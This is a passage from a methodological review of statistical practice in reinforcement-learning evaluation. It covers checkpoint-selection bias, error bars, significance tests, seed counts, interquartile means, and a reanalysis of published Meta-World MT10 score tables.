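Selecting on reach reduces the bias in the insertion rate but doesn't remove it, because every insertion is also a reach. Luck that raises one rate tends to raise the other. If $p_R$ and $p_I$ are the true reach and insertion rates, the correlation between the two outcomes in an episode is

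$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{p_I(1-p_R)}{p_R(1-p_I)}}.$$

This gives about 0.52 for ACT's last checkpoint. If three checkpoints were equally good at both steps, choosing the one with the highest insertion rate would inflate that rate by about 4.8 percentage points. Choosing by reach instead would inflate the insertion rate by about 2.5 points.

A looser condition can also lead to choosing the wrong checkpoint. ACT's insertion rate tripled between 40,000 and 100,000 steps, while its reach rate rose by only 6 points, from 54.7% to 60.9%. A checkpoint with a high insertion rate but an average reach rate might not have made the top three. For the two policies in the table, however, the selected checkpoint was the last one in training, so reporting the last checkpoint would have given the same scores.

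Zhu and colleagues used different rules elsewhere in the paper. For the simulated tasks of routing a wire through a clip and laying it in a channel, they reported results from the final checkpoint of each policy trained on demonstrations. For the physical robot, they chose the checkpoint with the lowest prediction error on unseen demonstrations. Lucky test episodes can't affect that choice, but the Minecraft results show that prediction error can be a poor guide to performance.

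### Testing the selected policies again

A second test can show how much of a best score was luck. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) tests a way to repair a robot-control model that had lost skill when compressed. On the layouts used for selection, the chosen checkpoint succeeded in 24 of 36 trials and the uncompressed model in 19. On new layouts, they succeeded in 18 and 17, so the lead fell from five successes to one. The checkpoints saved just before and just after the chosen one scored 20 and 21 on the new layouts, but the paper still reports the chosen checkpoint's 18. Selection luck may not explain the whole drop, because the training data included recordings from the selection layouts and the policy may have specialised to them.

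*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures, on a larger scale, how much of the gain from picking the best checkpoint is luck. It uses 75 language-model training runs and splits the test questions in half in 200 different ways. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck. Robot policies may differ, because when a policy gets much worse late in training, as DEAS did, picking an earlier checkpoint gives a real gain.

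When there are only a few checkpoints, researchers can publish every result. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports the best of three checkpoints, each with 20 trials per task on a real robot, and warns that this biases the success rates upward. At a true rate of 50%, the bias would be about 9 percentage points. For some comparisons, the paper also gives the results for each checkpoint. One controller succeeded in 8, 8 and 7 trials at the three checkpoints, and a version without a filter for very small movements succeeded in 4, 6 and 4. The first controller leads by two successes when each is scored at its best checkpoint and by three when each is scored at its last. It did better at every checkpoint, but the difference is too small to be statistically reliable.

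Repeating the tests at every checkpoint would separate noise from real change along the whole curve. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does this for policies that solve puzzles on a grid. It plays each of a run's 21 checkpoints once on 32 maps, then three more times with the policy unchanged and new random draws. Suppose that $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance among the four results of one checkpoint, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the checkpoints' averages. The variance due to real differences between checkpoints is then approximately

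$$V_{\text{real}} \approx V_{\text{between}} - \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{4}.$$

The second term is the noise left after averaging four results. Applying this calculation to the flat part of CARE's learning curves could show how much the policies themselves fluctuated between tests. The repeated tests would need new starting positions as well as new random draws.

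## Resampling studies: how many seeds are enough and which error bars to show

Researchers have to repeat the training to measure luck in training, because repeated tests of a saved policy only measure luck in testing. In a resampling study, they train one method far more often than a normal paper would, sometimes hundreds of times, and treat this pool as a stand-in for every run the method could produce. They then draw a few runs at random, say five, and analyse them as a complete experiment. Since the full pool gives nearly the right answer, they can check whether the five runs led to a wrong conclusion. They repeat the draw thousands of times to measure how often a five-seed experiment would be wrong.

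Most of these studies measure total reward on simulated walking robots, video games or small textbook problems. Some of their advice works less well for robot manipulation, because success rates on a single task can cluster near 0% and 100%.

### One method split into two groups

The earliest versions used very few runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) took runs that differed only in their seeds, put them at random into two groups of five, and plotted each group's average learning curve. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the two curves could look like the work of different methods. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, did the same with ten runs of TRPO, a standard training method, and compared the groups with a t-test. The result was t = −9.09 with a p-value of 0.0016.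 (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods are equally good.)

This split shows that identical methods can look different, but not how often they do. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a test with the usual 5% false-positive rate should find a difference in about six of them. The two figures are also averages over the whole training curve, not the result of a single comparison of five runs with five, in which a t of −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002.

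### What each error bar means

The table works out four error bars for CARE's ten runs on MT10.

| Error bar | CARE on MT10 | What it describes | With more seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.84 ± 0.16 | How far a typical run lies from the mean | Settles at the true spread |
| Standard error | 0.84 ± 0.051 | The typical error of the ten-run mean | Shrinks towards zero |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.72 to 0.96 | Where the method's true mean plausibly lies | Shrinks towards a point |
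| Tolerance interval | 0.38 to 1 | Where 90% of all runs should fall, with 95% confidence | Settles at the true range |

The last two rows assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Someone who plans to train CARE once needs the standard deviation or the tolerance interval, because they will get the score of one run, not the mean of ten. Someone comparing CARE with another method needs the confidence interval. The tolerance interval reaches nine times as far below the mean as the standard error does, so a caption has to specify the type of error bar.

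*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends tolerance intervals that don't assume a normal distribution, but these require many runs. It takes at least 46 runs to be 95% confident that the range from the worst run to the best contains at least 90% of all possible runs. With ten runs, the confidence is 26%.

Many readers treat one standard error on each side of the mean as a 68% interval. That would be correct if the researcher knew the true standard deviation. In practice, the researcher estimates it from the same few runs, and when those runs happen to agree, the error bar is too short. The t-distribution accounts for this. It replaces the usual 1.96 with a larger multiplier $t_n$ that depends on the number of seeds $n$, and gives the 95% interval

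$$\bar x \pm t_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the runs and $s$ is their standard deviation.

| Seeds | Coverage of ± 1 standard error | Coverage of ± 1.96 standard errors | Multiplier for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 12.71 |
| 3 | 58% | 81% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 63% | 88% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 66% | 92% | 2.26 |
| 30 | 67% | 94% | 2.05 |

If a paper with three seeds shades one standard error around its learning curve, a 95% band would be more than four times as wide. (*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes one standard error at ten seeds as a 50% interval, but that is the figure for two seeds.)

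### Welch's t-test and the bootstrap

Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the methods is statistically significant. If both means have the same standard error, the intervals stop overlapping when the means are about 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at the 5% level when they are about 2.8 apart. Researchers should therefore test the difference itself.

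Welch's t-test divides the gap between the two means by the standard error of that gap:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}}}.$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of seeds. The ordinary t-test assumes that both methods vary equally from run to run, and Welch's version doesn't. The researcher compares $t$ with a threshold that depends on the degrees of freedom,

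$$\nu \approx \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_1^4}{N_1^2(N_1-1)} + \dfrac{s_2^4}{N_2^2(N_2-1)}}.$$

With ten seeds per method and similar spreads, $\nu$ is about 18 and the threshold is 2.10. If the methods are equally good and the test's assumptions hold, $|t|$ exceeds the threshold in 5% of experiments. Statisticians call a difference significant when $|t|$ exceeds the threshold.

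The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. If each method has five scores, the researcher draws five at random from the first method's scores, allowing repeats, does the same for the second method, and records the difference between the two means. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form the interval. If the interval excludes zero, the difference counts as significant.

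Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, applied both tests to two sets of five HalfCheetah runs, all from the same implementation of DDPG, another standard training method. Both tests still found a significant difference in reward between the sets, with a p-value of 0.031 from Welch's test and a bootstrap interval of 259 to 1,564 for the difference.

To measure how often statistical tests detect a difference that doesn't exist, Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of equal size from 42 runs of one method. With five runs per group, the bootstrap detected a false difference in about 10% of draws, and Welch's test in slightly more than 5%. They therefore prefer Welch's test, advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 seeds, and suggest a significance level stricter than 5%.

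An example with three runs shows why bootstrap intervals from few runs are too narrow. A resample consists entirely of the lowest run with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest run to the highest. If scores fall symmetrically around the true mean, all three runs land on the same side of it a quarter of the time, and the interval contains the true mean in only 75% of experiments.

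Pooling tasks helps make bootstrap confidence intervals more reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* resamples the runs of each Atari game separately and then computes one score over all 26 games, so ten runs per game provide 260 results. The paper tested the intervals by drawing 10,000 smaller sets from 200 runs per game of the baseline DER. The intervals were good with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The paper also describes the bootstrap as less useful for a single task with few runs.

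The same paper recommends reporting intervals for the size of a difference instead of significance tests. It points out that readers tend to take "not significant" as evidence of no difference, and that with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. The choice matters less than it may seem, because a 95% interval for the difference shows both the range of plausible sizes and whether the difference is significant at the 5% level.

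### How many seeds a 10-point gap needs

False positives are only half of the problem, since a test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If two methods have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, which includes both seed variance and rollout noise, the number of seeds each method needs to detect a gap $\Delta$ is approximately

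$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for the customary power of 80%, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With CARE's standard deviation of 0.16 and a gap of 10 percentage points,

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.16^2 \times 7.85}{0.10^2} \approx 40.2.$$

That rounds up to 41, and using the t-distribution adds one more, so the comparison needs 42 seeds per method. At 20 million training steps per run, the 84 runs would take about 1.7 billion steps.

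The next table shows the effect of using other numbers of seeds. The last column gives the smallest observed gap that counts as significant if both samples have a standard deviation of 0.16.

| Seeds per method | Chance of detecting a true 10-point gap | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 36 |
| 5 | 14% | 23 |
| 10 | 26% | 15 |
| 20 | 49% | 10 |
| 42 | 81% | 7 |

With ten seeds, a true 10-point gap is usually statistically significant only when chance raises the measured gap to 15 points or more. If researchers publish only significant results, the published gaps will therefore be too large on average, even if every paper reports a final score instead of a maximum.

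The required number of seeds grows with the square of the standard deviation and shrinks with the square of the gap between methods. At a standard deviation of 0.16, a 5-point gap needs 161 seeds per method and a 2-point gap about 1,000. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training (further training of an existing model), applies the same formula to a standard deviation of about 0.05 and gets 16 seeds for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

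Researchers don't know the standard deviation before they start, so *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds followed by a power calculation. But after ten runs, the plausible range for CARE's standard deviation is 0.11 to 0.29, which means the study could need from about 20 seeds to more than 130. A pilot of 20 runs narrows the requirement to between about 24 and 86 seeds, which supports Colas and colleagues' advice to use at least 20. In their example, a five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, so the researcher chooses seven seeds instead of 17. They suggest always using more seeds than the calculation gives.

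Sharing randomness between methods can reduce the number of seeds needed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs every variant with the same 50 seeds and analyses the 50 differences between matched runs. If matched runs have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be for independent runs, and so is the number of seeds needed. Pairing does not reduce that number if the runs are uncorrelated, as they may well be when two methods use different networks.

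### Two-peaked scores

Welch's test assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checked this with 100 runs of each of two methods, PPO and SAC, on 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the distributions passed a test for the bell-curve shape. With 100 runs, such a test also detects departures too small to affect Welch's test, so we can infer little from the 32% alone about how badly Welch's test performs. But some of the distributions had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean.

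Success rates have the same problem when learning is all-or-nothing. If a share $q$ of runs learns the task, the band's lower end is $q - \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. When more than half the runs succeed, this is above zero, so the band leaves out every failed run.

When every run scores 0 or 1, we can calculate exactly how often a test will find a difference. With five runs per method on one task, Welch's test gives a significant result only if the successes split 5 to 0, 5 to 1 or 4 to 0. If both methods learn half the time, this happens in about 2% of experiments, so false positives are rare. But if one method learns 90% of the time and the other 50%, the test detects the 40-point gap in only 12% of experiments. A power calculation that assumes normally distributed scores with the same standard deviations would give about 26%.

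The bootstrap does better than Welch's test here, detecting the same gap in 31% of experiments with a false-positive rate of about 6%. Welch's test, which Colas and colleagues prefer, is therefore not the best choice for every kind of score, and tests designed for counts of successes and failures are a more natural choice in this case. An MT10 score averages ten tasks, which brings it closer to a bell curve unless the tasks tend to fail together. Welch's test is therefore safer for the suite average than for a single task.

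Rank-based tests don't assume that scores are normally distributed. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compares one of them, the Mann-Whitney test, with other tests on skewed and two-peaked scores. With three seeds per method, a two-sided Mann-Whitney test cannot reach the 5% level. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

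### The interquartile mean and the runs it drops

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* ran five methods 100 times on each of the 26 games and drew 100,000 smaller sets from those runs. The median over games, the usual summary on this benchmark, was very noisy. Using it to show that one method was better than another took about 25 runs when the true improvement was 25%, and about 100 when it was 10%. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For the method SPR, using five runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competitor.

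The paper recommends the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. For $n$ scores in ascending order, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, the version in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) is

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(j)}, \qquad k = \lfloor n/4 \rfloor.$$

That paper first computed its main results with three seeds and later extended them to nine. The IQM drops the two best and two worst of nine runs, but with three seeds $k$ is zero, so it drops none and equals the ordinary mean.

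The main argument for the IQM is that it ignores extreme scores, but this argument is much weaker for success rates than for Atari scores. On Atari, two methods scored above 50 on one of 55 games, on a scale where an average human scores 1, so that game alone added about 0.9 to each method's mean. The IQM ignores such extremes and varies much less from sample to sample than the median. A success rate can't exceed 1, so one task out of ten can raise an MT10 average by at most 10 percentage points.

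The IQM can also hide failures. The table shows three summaries of the results from a very large number of runs on a task that each run either learns perfectly or never learns.

| Share of runs that learn | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

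A method that fails in a quarter of its runs gets the same IQM as one that never fails. Pooling scores across tasks can hide poor performance on whole tasks in the same way. In the earlier example, two MT10 policies both have a mean of 0.84, but one always solves eight tasks and rarely solves the other two. With ten seeds, that policy has 100 scores, and the 20 low ones all fall in the bottom quarter, so the IQM leaves them out and comes to 1.00. The other policy, which is equally good at every task, has an IQM of about 0.84.

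This has happened in published rankings. In *SUN* (2026), which tests exploration methods in simulated mazes, one version of the method collapses on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. It ranks second by IQM but fifth by median, which the paper attributes to the IQM trimming away those seeds. *SUN* still defends the IQM as a measure of typical performance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* objects to dropping failed runs of a single method, since the failures are part of how the method behaves, but accepts the IQM across collections of environments where some are trivial and others nearly impossible. The MT10 example shows that even this use has a drawback if the benchmark is meant to measure whether one policy can learn every task.

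*Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (2024) reports the IQM for rewards over ten seeds but a plain average for Meta-World success rates over five. The plain average is better for success rates, provided the paper also shows how the runs differ.

### Showing every run

Tanaka and Mahmood propose plotting every run's learning curve in a pale colour and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Each curve then shows how a policy actually performed, whereas a mean curve may fall where there are no runs if some runs learn and others don't. For a single number, they divide the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles by the range of possible scores. Success rates don't need this division because they already range from 0 to 1. With only five or ten runs, these percentiles are close to the worst and best runs, and they acknowledge that the measure depends on having enough runs.

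*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends performance profiles, which plot the share of all run-and-task scores above each threshold. On MT10 with ten seeds, a profile that stays at 80% from a threshold of 0.3 to nearly 1 would show that a fifth of the task-seed combinations had largely failed. It wouldn't show whether two tasks failed for every seed or two seeds failed on every task. A ten-by-ten grid of success rates, with a row for each task and a column for each seed, would show this and takes up little space.

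Another option is to treat each training run as one success or failure. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* counts how many of its 50 seeds reach the second phase of a task in most test episodes. It gives a Wilson interval for the probability that a new seed would do so. If all 50 seeds succeed, the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

None of these displays can show a failure that didn't occur in the sample. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, DQN fails badly in about 5% of its runs on a small navigation problem. A sample of ten runs contains no failure about 60% of the time. The paper shows one such sample, in which most of the standard intervals miss the true mean. It found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for the mean. But 20 runs still contain no failure 36% of the time, and 59 runs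 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Why the recommended numbers differ

Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a fixed number of runs. Later studies have given figures from about five to more than a thousand, largely because they set different goals.

The lowest figure, five seeds, comes from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a fast simulator for reinforcement learning with safety limits. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added seeds. Its half-width, averaged over methods, tasks and the two scores (reward and safety cost), fell from about 90% of the mean at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. They conclude that seeds past the fifth add little on most tasks, though they use ten for their main results.

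Much of this early narrowing probably comes from the interval formula. The multiplier falls from 12.7 at two seeds to 2.8 at five, and if the measured spread stayed constant, the width of a t-interval would halve between three and five seeds. Comparisons can also remain unreliable after the gains slow down. On a success rate of 0.84, a half-width of 22% would be about 18 percentage points. The hardest tasks still had half-widths of about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy. On two tasks, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar results.

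The highest seed count comes from Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They ran each of eight methods about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic problems. From these runs they drew 1,000 artificial experiments at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked how often bootstrap intervals for the overall scores failed. When every problem counted equally, the intervals reached the stated 95% reliability only above 100 seeds according to the text, although a caption gives 50. With weights chosen so that no method could win just because the weighting favoured it, the caption gives 10 or 100 seeds, depending on the version. They estimate that finding the best method under such weights could take 1,000 seeds or more.

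These requirements are much stricter than those of a single comparison. To allow for many comparisons, Jordan and colleagues divide the permitted 5% error by the 112 combinations of method and problem, so each interval has a nominal confidence of 99.96%. With 10,000 bootstrap resamples, only about two lie beyond each end of such an interval. They also count two methods as tied whenever their intervals overlap. For bell-shaped scores, two methods then need a gap of about seven standard errors to be told apart, compared with 2.8 in a single two-sided test, and that takes about six times as many seeds. Comparing one new method with one baseline doesn't require this much protection, but naming the best of eight methods requires some.

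Jordan and colleagues expect that few researchers can do so many runs. They propose making weaker claims about rankings and adding experiments that test how a method works. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and 35% included such an experiment.

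## Published tables and re-runs: the Meta-World MT10 comparisons

Researchers rarely train every competing method themselves. In several MT10 papers, they copied the baseline scores that Sodhani and colleagues published with CARE and added rows for a new method. We can follow the same numbers from table to table and, in a few cases, compare them with a re-run.

### 88% with one seed, 61% with ten

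The series starts with two baselines from the original Meta-World paper, both using SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Yu and colleagues reported a success rate on MT10 of 39.5% for multi-task SAC, which trains one network for all tasks, and 88% for multi-headed SAC, which gives each task its own output layer on top of a shared network. They concluded that separate output layers can greatly improve multi-task learning.

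Sodhani and colleagues retrained both methods with ten seeds. They blame the number of seeds for the drop from 88% to 61%, because the 88% came from a single run. The drop is 27 percentage points, which they call a 44% change, measured relative to the lower score. Both papers also tested the two methods on MT50, the suite of all 50 tasks.

| Method and suite | Yu and colleagues | Sodhani and colleagues, ten seeds |
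|---|---|---|
| Multi-task SAC, MT10 | 39.5% | 49% ± 7.3 |
| Multi-headed SAC, MT10 | 88% | 61% ± 3.6 |
| Multi-task SAC, MT50 | 28.8% | 36% ± 1.3 |
| Multi-headed SAC, MT50 | 35.9% | 45% ± 6.4 |

Three of the four scores rose by 7 to 10 points in the re-run. The original set-up therefore didn't produce higher scores in general, which makes it more likely that the 88% was a lucky result.

How lucky the 0.88 run was depends on the scoring rule. The ten runs of multi-headed SAC have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so only about one new run in 40 would reach 0.88 at a fixed evaluation point. But if each run is scored by its best value, luck raises the score more than it raises the peak of a ten-run average. Suppose the true success rate stays constant over 200 tests of 50 independent episodes each. A method whose ten-run average peaks at 0.61 then has a true success rate of about 0.55, and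 the best value of a single run would average 0.74. If Yu and colleagues tested on a similar schedule, taking the maximum of one run could explain 13 of the 27 points between 0.61 and 0.88. The other 14 points are about one and a half times the standard deviation of the lasting differences between runs, so a good but not extraordinary run could explain them.

Taking each task's maximum separately would inflate the score even more. The phrase "average maximum success rate" suggests that Yu and colleagues did this, but the table with the 88% refers only to "average success rates". If they tested on five episodes at a time, a policy that solves a task half the time would have a 99.8% chance of getting a perfect score at least once in 200 tests.

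The re-run also weakens the conclusion about separate output layers. The multi-headed version's lead on MT10 falls from 48.5 points to 12, and Welch's test on the ten-seed figures gives a p-value of 0.16. It still scores higher on both suites, so separate layers may well help, but the evidence for a large effect came from one run.

### How the baseline rows spread

Most of the later methods in the series change how training combines the ten tasks. Each task has its own gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network would improve that task fastest, and these directions often conflict. CAGrad computes an update close to the average gradient that also helps the task that gains least. Nash-MTL treats the choice of update as a bargaining game between the tasks. MoCo corrects a bias that comes from estimating each gradient from a small sample.

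*FAMO* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that adjusts the weight of each task so that all tasks improve at similar rates. It needs less computation because it does not compute every task's gradient. *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (Xiao, Ban and Ji, 2023) proposed SDMGrad, which keeps the update near a chosen direction such as the average gradient. FairGrad and ConicGrad (2025) later extended the series.

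Many papers report the same scores for multi-task SAC (0.49), PCGrad (0.72) and a separate SAC policy for each task (0.90), sometimes rounded to fewer decimals. Copying these scores saves a lot of computation. Ten MT10 runs take 200 million training steps, and some methods are slow. Xiao and colleagues list 87.4 seconds of training time per episode for Nash-MTL and 4.2 seconds for FAMO.

But papers that copy a result also copy its random error. If PCGrad's ten runs happened to score low, every later method compared with the copied result looks better than it should. Five papers that each beat the copied 0.72 therefore provide less evidence than five papers that each retrained PCGrad and beat the new result.

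A new method can also get more tuning than the copied baselines. Xiao and colleagues tried ten values of SDMGrad's main setting, and CAGrad's developers tried three values of theirs. Suppose the setting had no effect, each value had its own ten training runs, and the researchers kept the value with the highest MT10 score. The best of CAGrad's three mean scores would then be about 0.04 too high, given its standard error of 0.045. The best of SDMGrad's ten would be about 0.05 too high, if the "± 0.10" after its score is a standard deviation over ten runs.

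A method's rank also depends on which other methods the table includes. Xiao and colleagues describe SDMGrad's success rate of 0.84 as the second best among the methods they compare. Their table leaves out CARE, which also scored 0.84. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, since CARE uses written task descriptions that the other methods don't have, but readers of that table alone can't see the tie.

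### Which scoring rule lies behind each row

A copied score can be compared with a new one only if both were calculated by the same rule. The table gives the rule for each main row.

| Method | Score | Runs | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 0.84 ± 0.051 | 10 | Best average value |
| CAGrad | 0.83 ± 0.045 | 10 | Best average value |
| MoCo | 0.75 ± 0.050 | 5 | Best average value |
| Nash-MTL | 0.91 ± 0.031 | 10 | Unclear: best average value or peak score |
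| FAMO | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 10 | Not in the main text, which says that the settings match CAGrad's |
| SDMGrad | 0.84 ± 0.10 | Not in the main text | Not in the main text |

FairGrad's score is also a best average value over ten seeds.

MoCo's score has a small advantage because it averages only five runs, so its curve is noisier. On a flat curve at about 0.75, rollout noise would raise the maximum by up to 0.075 with five seeds and 0.053 with ten. A five-seed method would therefore gain about two percentage points over the ten-seed methods in the same table.

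The uncertainty about Nash-MTL matters more. In the published description, each of ten seeds is scored by its best average over tasks across all evaluation steps, and the ten scores are then averaged. Read literally, that is a peak score. The wording could also be a loose account of the usual rule, since the experiment otherwise follows the CARE set-up.

The two readings can differ by more than Nash-MTL's lead over its rivals. If a method scores 0.83 by best average value, as CAGrad does, and its curve is flat over 200 tests of 50 independent episodes each, the same runs would have a peak score of about 0.92. This is an upper estimate, because shared starting positions and differences in difficulty between tasks both reduce the noise. Still, if Nash-MTL's 0.91 is a peak score, it doesn't show that Nash-MTL is better than CAGrad.

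### Which leads pass a significance test

Welch's test needs only the means, the standard errors and the numbers of runs, so readers can apply it to printed tables. The next table shows the results for some of the ten-run methods. Its p-values don't account for each score being a maximum.

| Comparison | Gap | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE and PCGrad | 0.12 | 2.16 | 0.051 |
| CARE and Soft Modularization | 0.11 | 1.65 | 0.12 |
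| CARE and SAC with FiLM | 0.09 | 1.43 | 0.17 |
| CAGrad and PCGrad | 0.11 | 2.20 | 0.047 |
| FAMO and PCGrad | 0.11 | 2.01 | 0.07 |
| Nash-MTL and PCGrad | 0.19 | 5.00 | 0.0001 |
| Nash-MTL and CAGrad | 0.08 | 1.46 | 0.16 |
| Nash-MTL and CARE | 0.07 | 1.17 | 0.26 |

(FiLM is a general technique that uses the task description to adjust the network's internal values.)

The p-value for CARE's lead over PCGrad is almost exactly 0.05. CAGrad's lead is smaller but significant at the 5% level, because its runs vary slightly less. Neither result means much, because the scores are reported to only two decimals. An unrounded gap of 0.13 between CARE and PCGrad would give a p-value of about 0.04, and a gap of 0.11 would give about 0.07.

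Sodhani and colleagues mark CARE's lead over PCGrad as significant, which rounding could explain, but rounding can't explain two other marks in their paper. After 100,000 steps per task, CARE scored 0.36 ± 0.035 and SAC with FiLM scored 0.27 ± 0.037, which gives t = 1.77 and a p-value of 0.09. After the full training, a version of CARE with ten encoders, six of them active, scored 0.71 ± 0.051, which gives t = 1.80 against the main version. With ten runs per method, the threshold for a two-tailed test is about 2.10. Both values exceed 1.73, the threshold for a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. All the significance marks in their MT10 comparisons would fit a one-tailed test, although their appendix describes a two-tailed one.

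The scores at the top of the list are too close to rank. If the true gap between Nash-MTL and CARE were 0.07, an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 60 seeds per method. Liu and colleagues write that FAMO beats PCGrad "by a large margin". The reported gap of 11 points is large, but ten runs leave some doubt about whether even that gap is real.

### The re-run of Nash-MTL

Liu and colleagues retrained Nash-MTL. They explain in a footnote that they print both the original scores and their own because they couldn't reproduce its MT10 results exactly. Nash-MTL is slow because it recalculates the task weights at every step, so both papers also tested faster versions that recalculate them once every 50 or 100 steps.

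| Weights recalculated | Original | Re-run by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.91 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.13 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.10 |
| Every 100 steps | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |

The table's heading says that the number after "±" is a standard error. For the re-runs, that number is close to the largest value that is mathematically possible. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the scores of $n$ runs and $m$ their mean. A score between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the sum of the $x_i^2$ is at most the sum of the $x_i$, which is $nm$. The sample variance is therefore at most

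$$s^2 = \frac{\sum_i x_i^2 - n m^2}{n-1} \le \frac{n\,m(1-m)}{n-1}.$$

The standard error is $s/\sqrt n$, so

$$\text{standard error} \le \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n-1}}.$$

With a mean of 0.80 and ten runs, the limit is 0.133, which occurs only if eight runs score exactly 1 and two score exactly 0.

The next table gives each row's variance as a share of the maximum. The last column repeats the calculation for the re-runs, assuming the printed number is a standard deviation.

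| Row | Share of maximum variance | If the number is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task SAC, 0.49 ± 0.073 | 19% | |
| CARE, 0.84 ± 0.051 | 17% | |
| Nash-MTL, original, 0.91 ± 0.031 | 11% | |
| FAMO, 0.83 ± 0.05 | 16% | |
| Nash-MTL re-run, every step, 0.80 ± 0.13 | 95% | 10% |
| Nash-MTL re-run, every 50 steps, 0.76 ± 0.10 | 49% | 5% |
| Nash-MTL re-run, every 100 steps, 0.80 ± 0.12 | 81% | 8% |

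A standard error of 0.13 would require an unusual set of ten runs, with about eight solving nearly everything and two solving nearly nothing. Even allowing for rounding in both printed numbers, no run could have scored between 0.34 and 0.66. For comparison, Sodhani and colleagues' separate policies for each task averaged 0.90, and their weakest method already scored 0.13 after a twentieth of the training. A standard error of 0.13 is still possible, because crashed runs could score zero. But if 0.13 were the standard deviation, the re-run would be in line with the other rows, with a standard error of 0.041.

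The same question applies to SDMGrad's 0.84 ± 0.10. If the 0.10 is a standard error over ten runs, the variance between runs would be 67% of the maximum possible. With fewer runs, the largest possible standard error is higher, so what the 0.10 represents can't be determined from the arithmetic alone.

If the 0.13 for Nash-MTL is a standard error, the drop from 0.91 to 0.80 has a p-value of 0.43 and could easily be chance. If it is a standard deviation, the p-value is 0.048. All three versions scored lower in the re-run, by an average of 9 points. If their runs were independent, that average is 1.3 times its standard error on the first reading and 3.3 times on the second. On the second reading, which is more plausible, the re-run did perform worse than the original.

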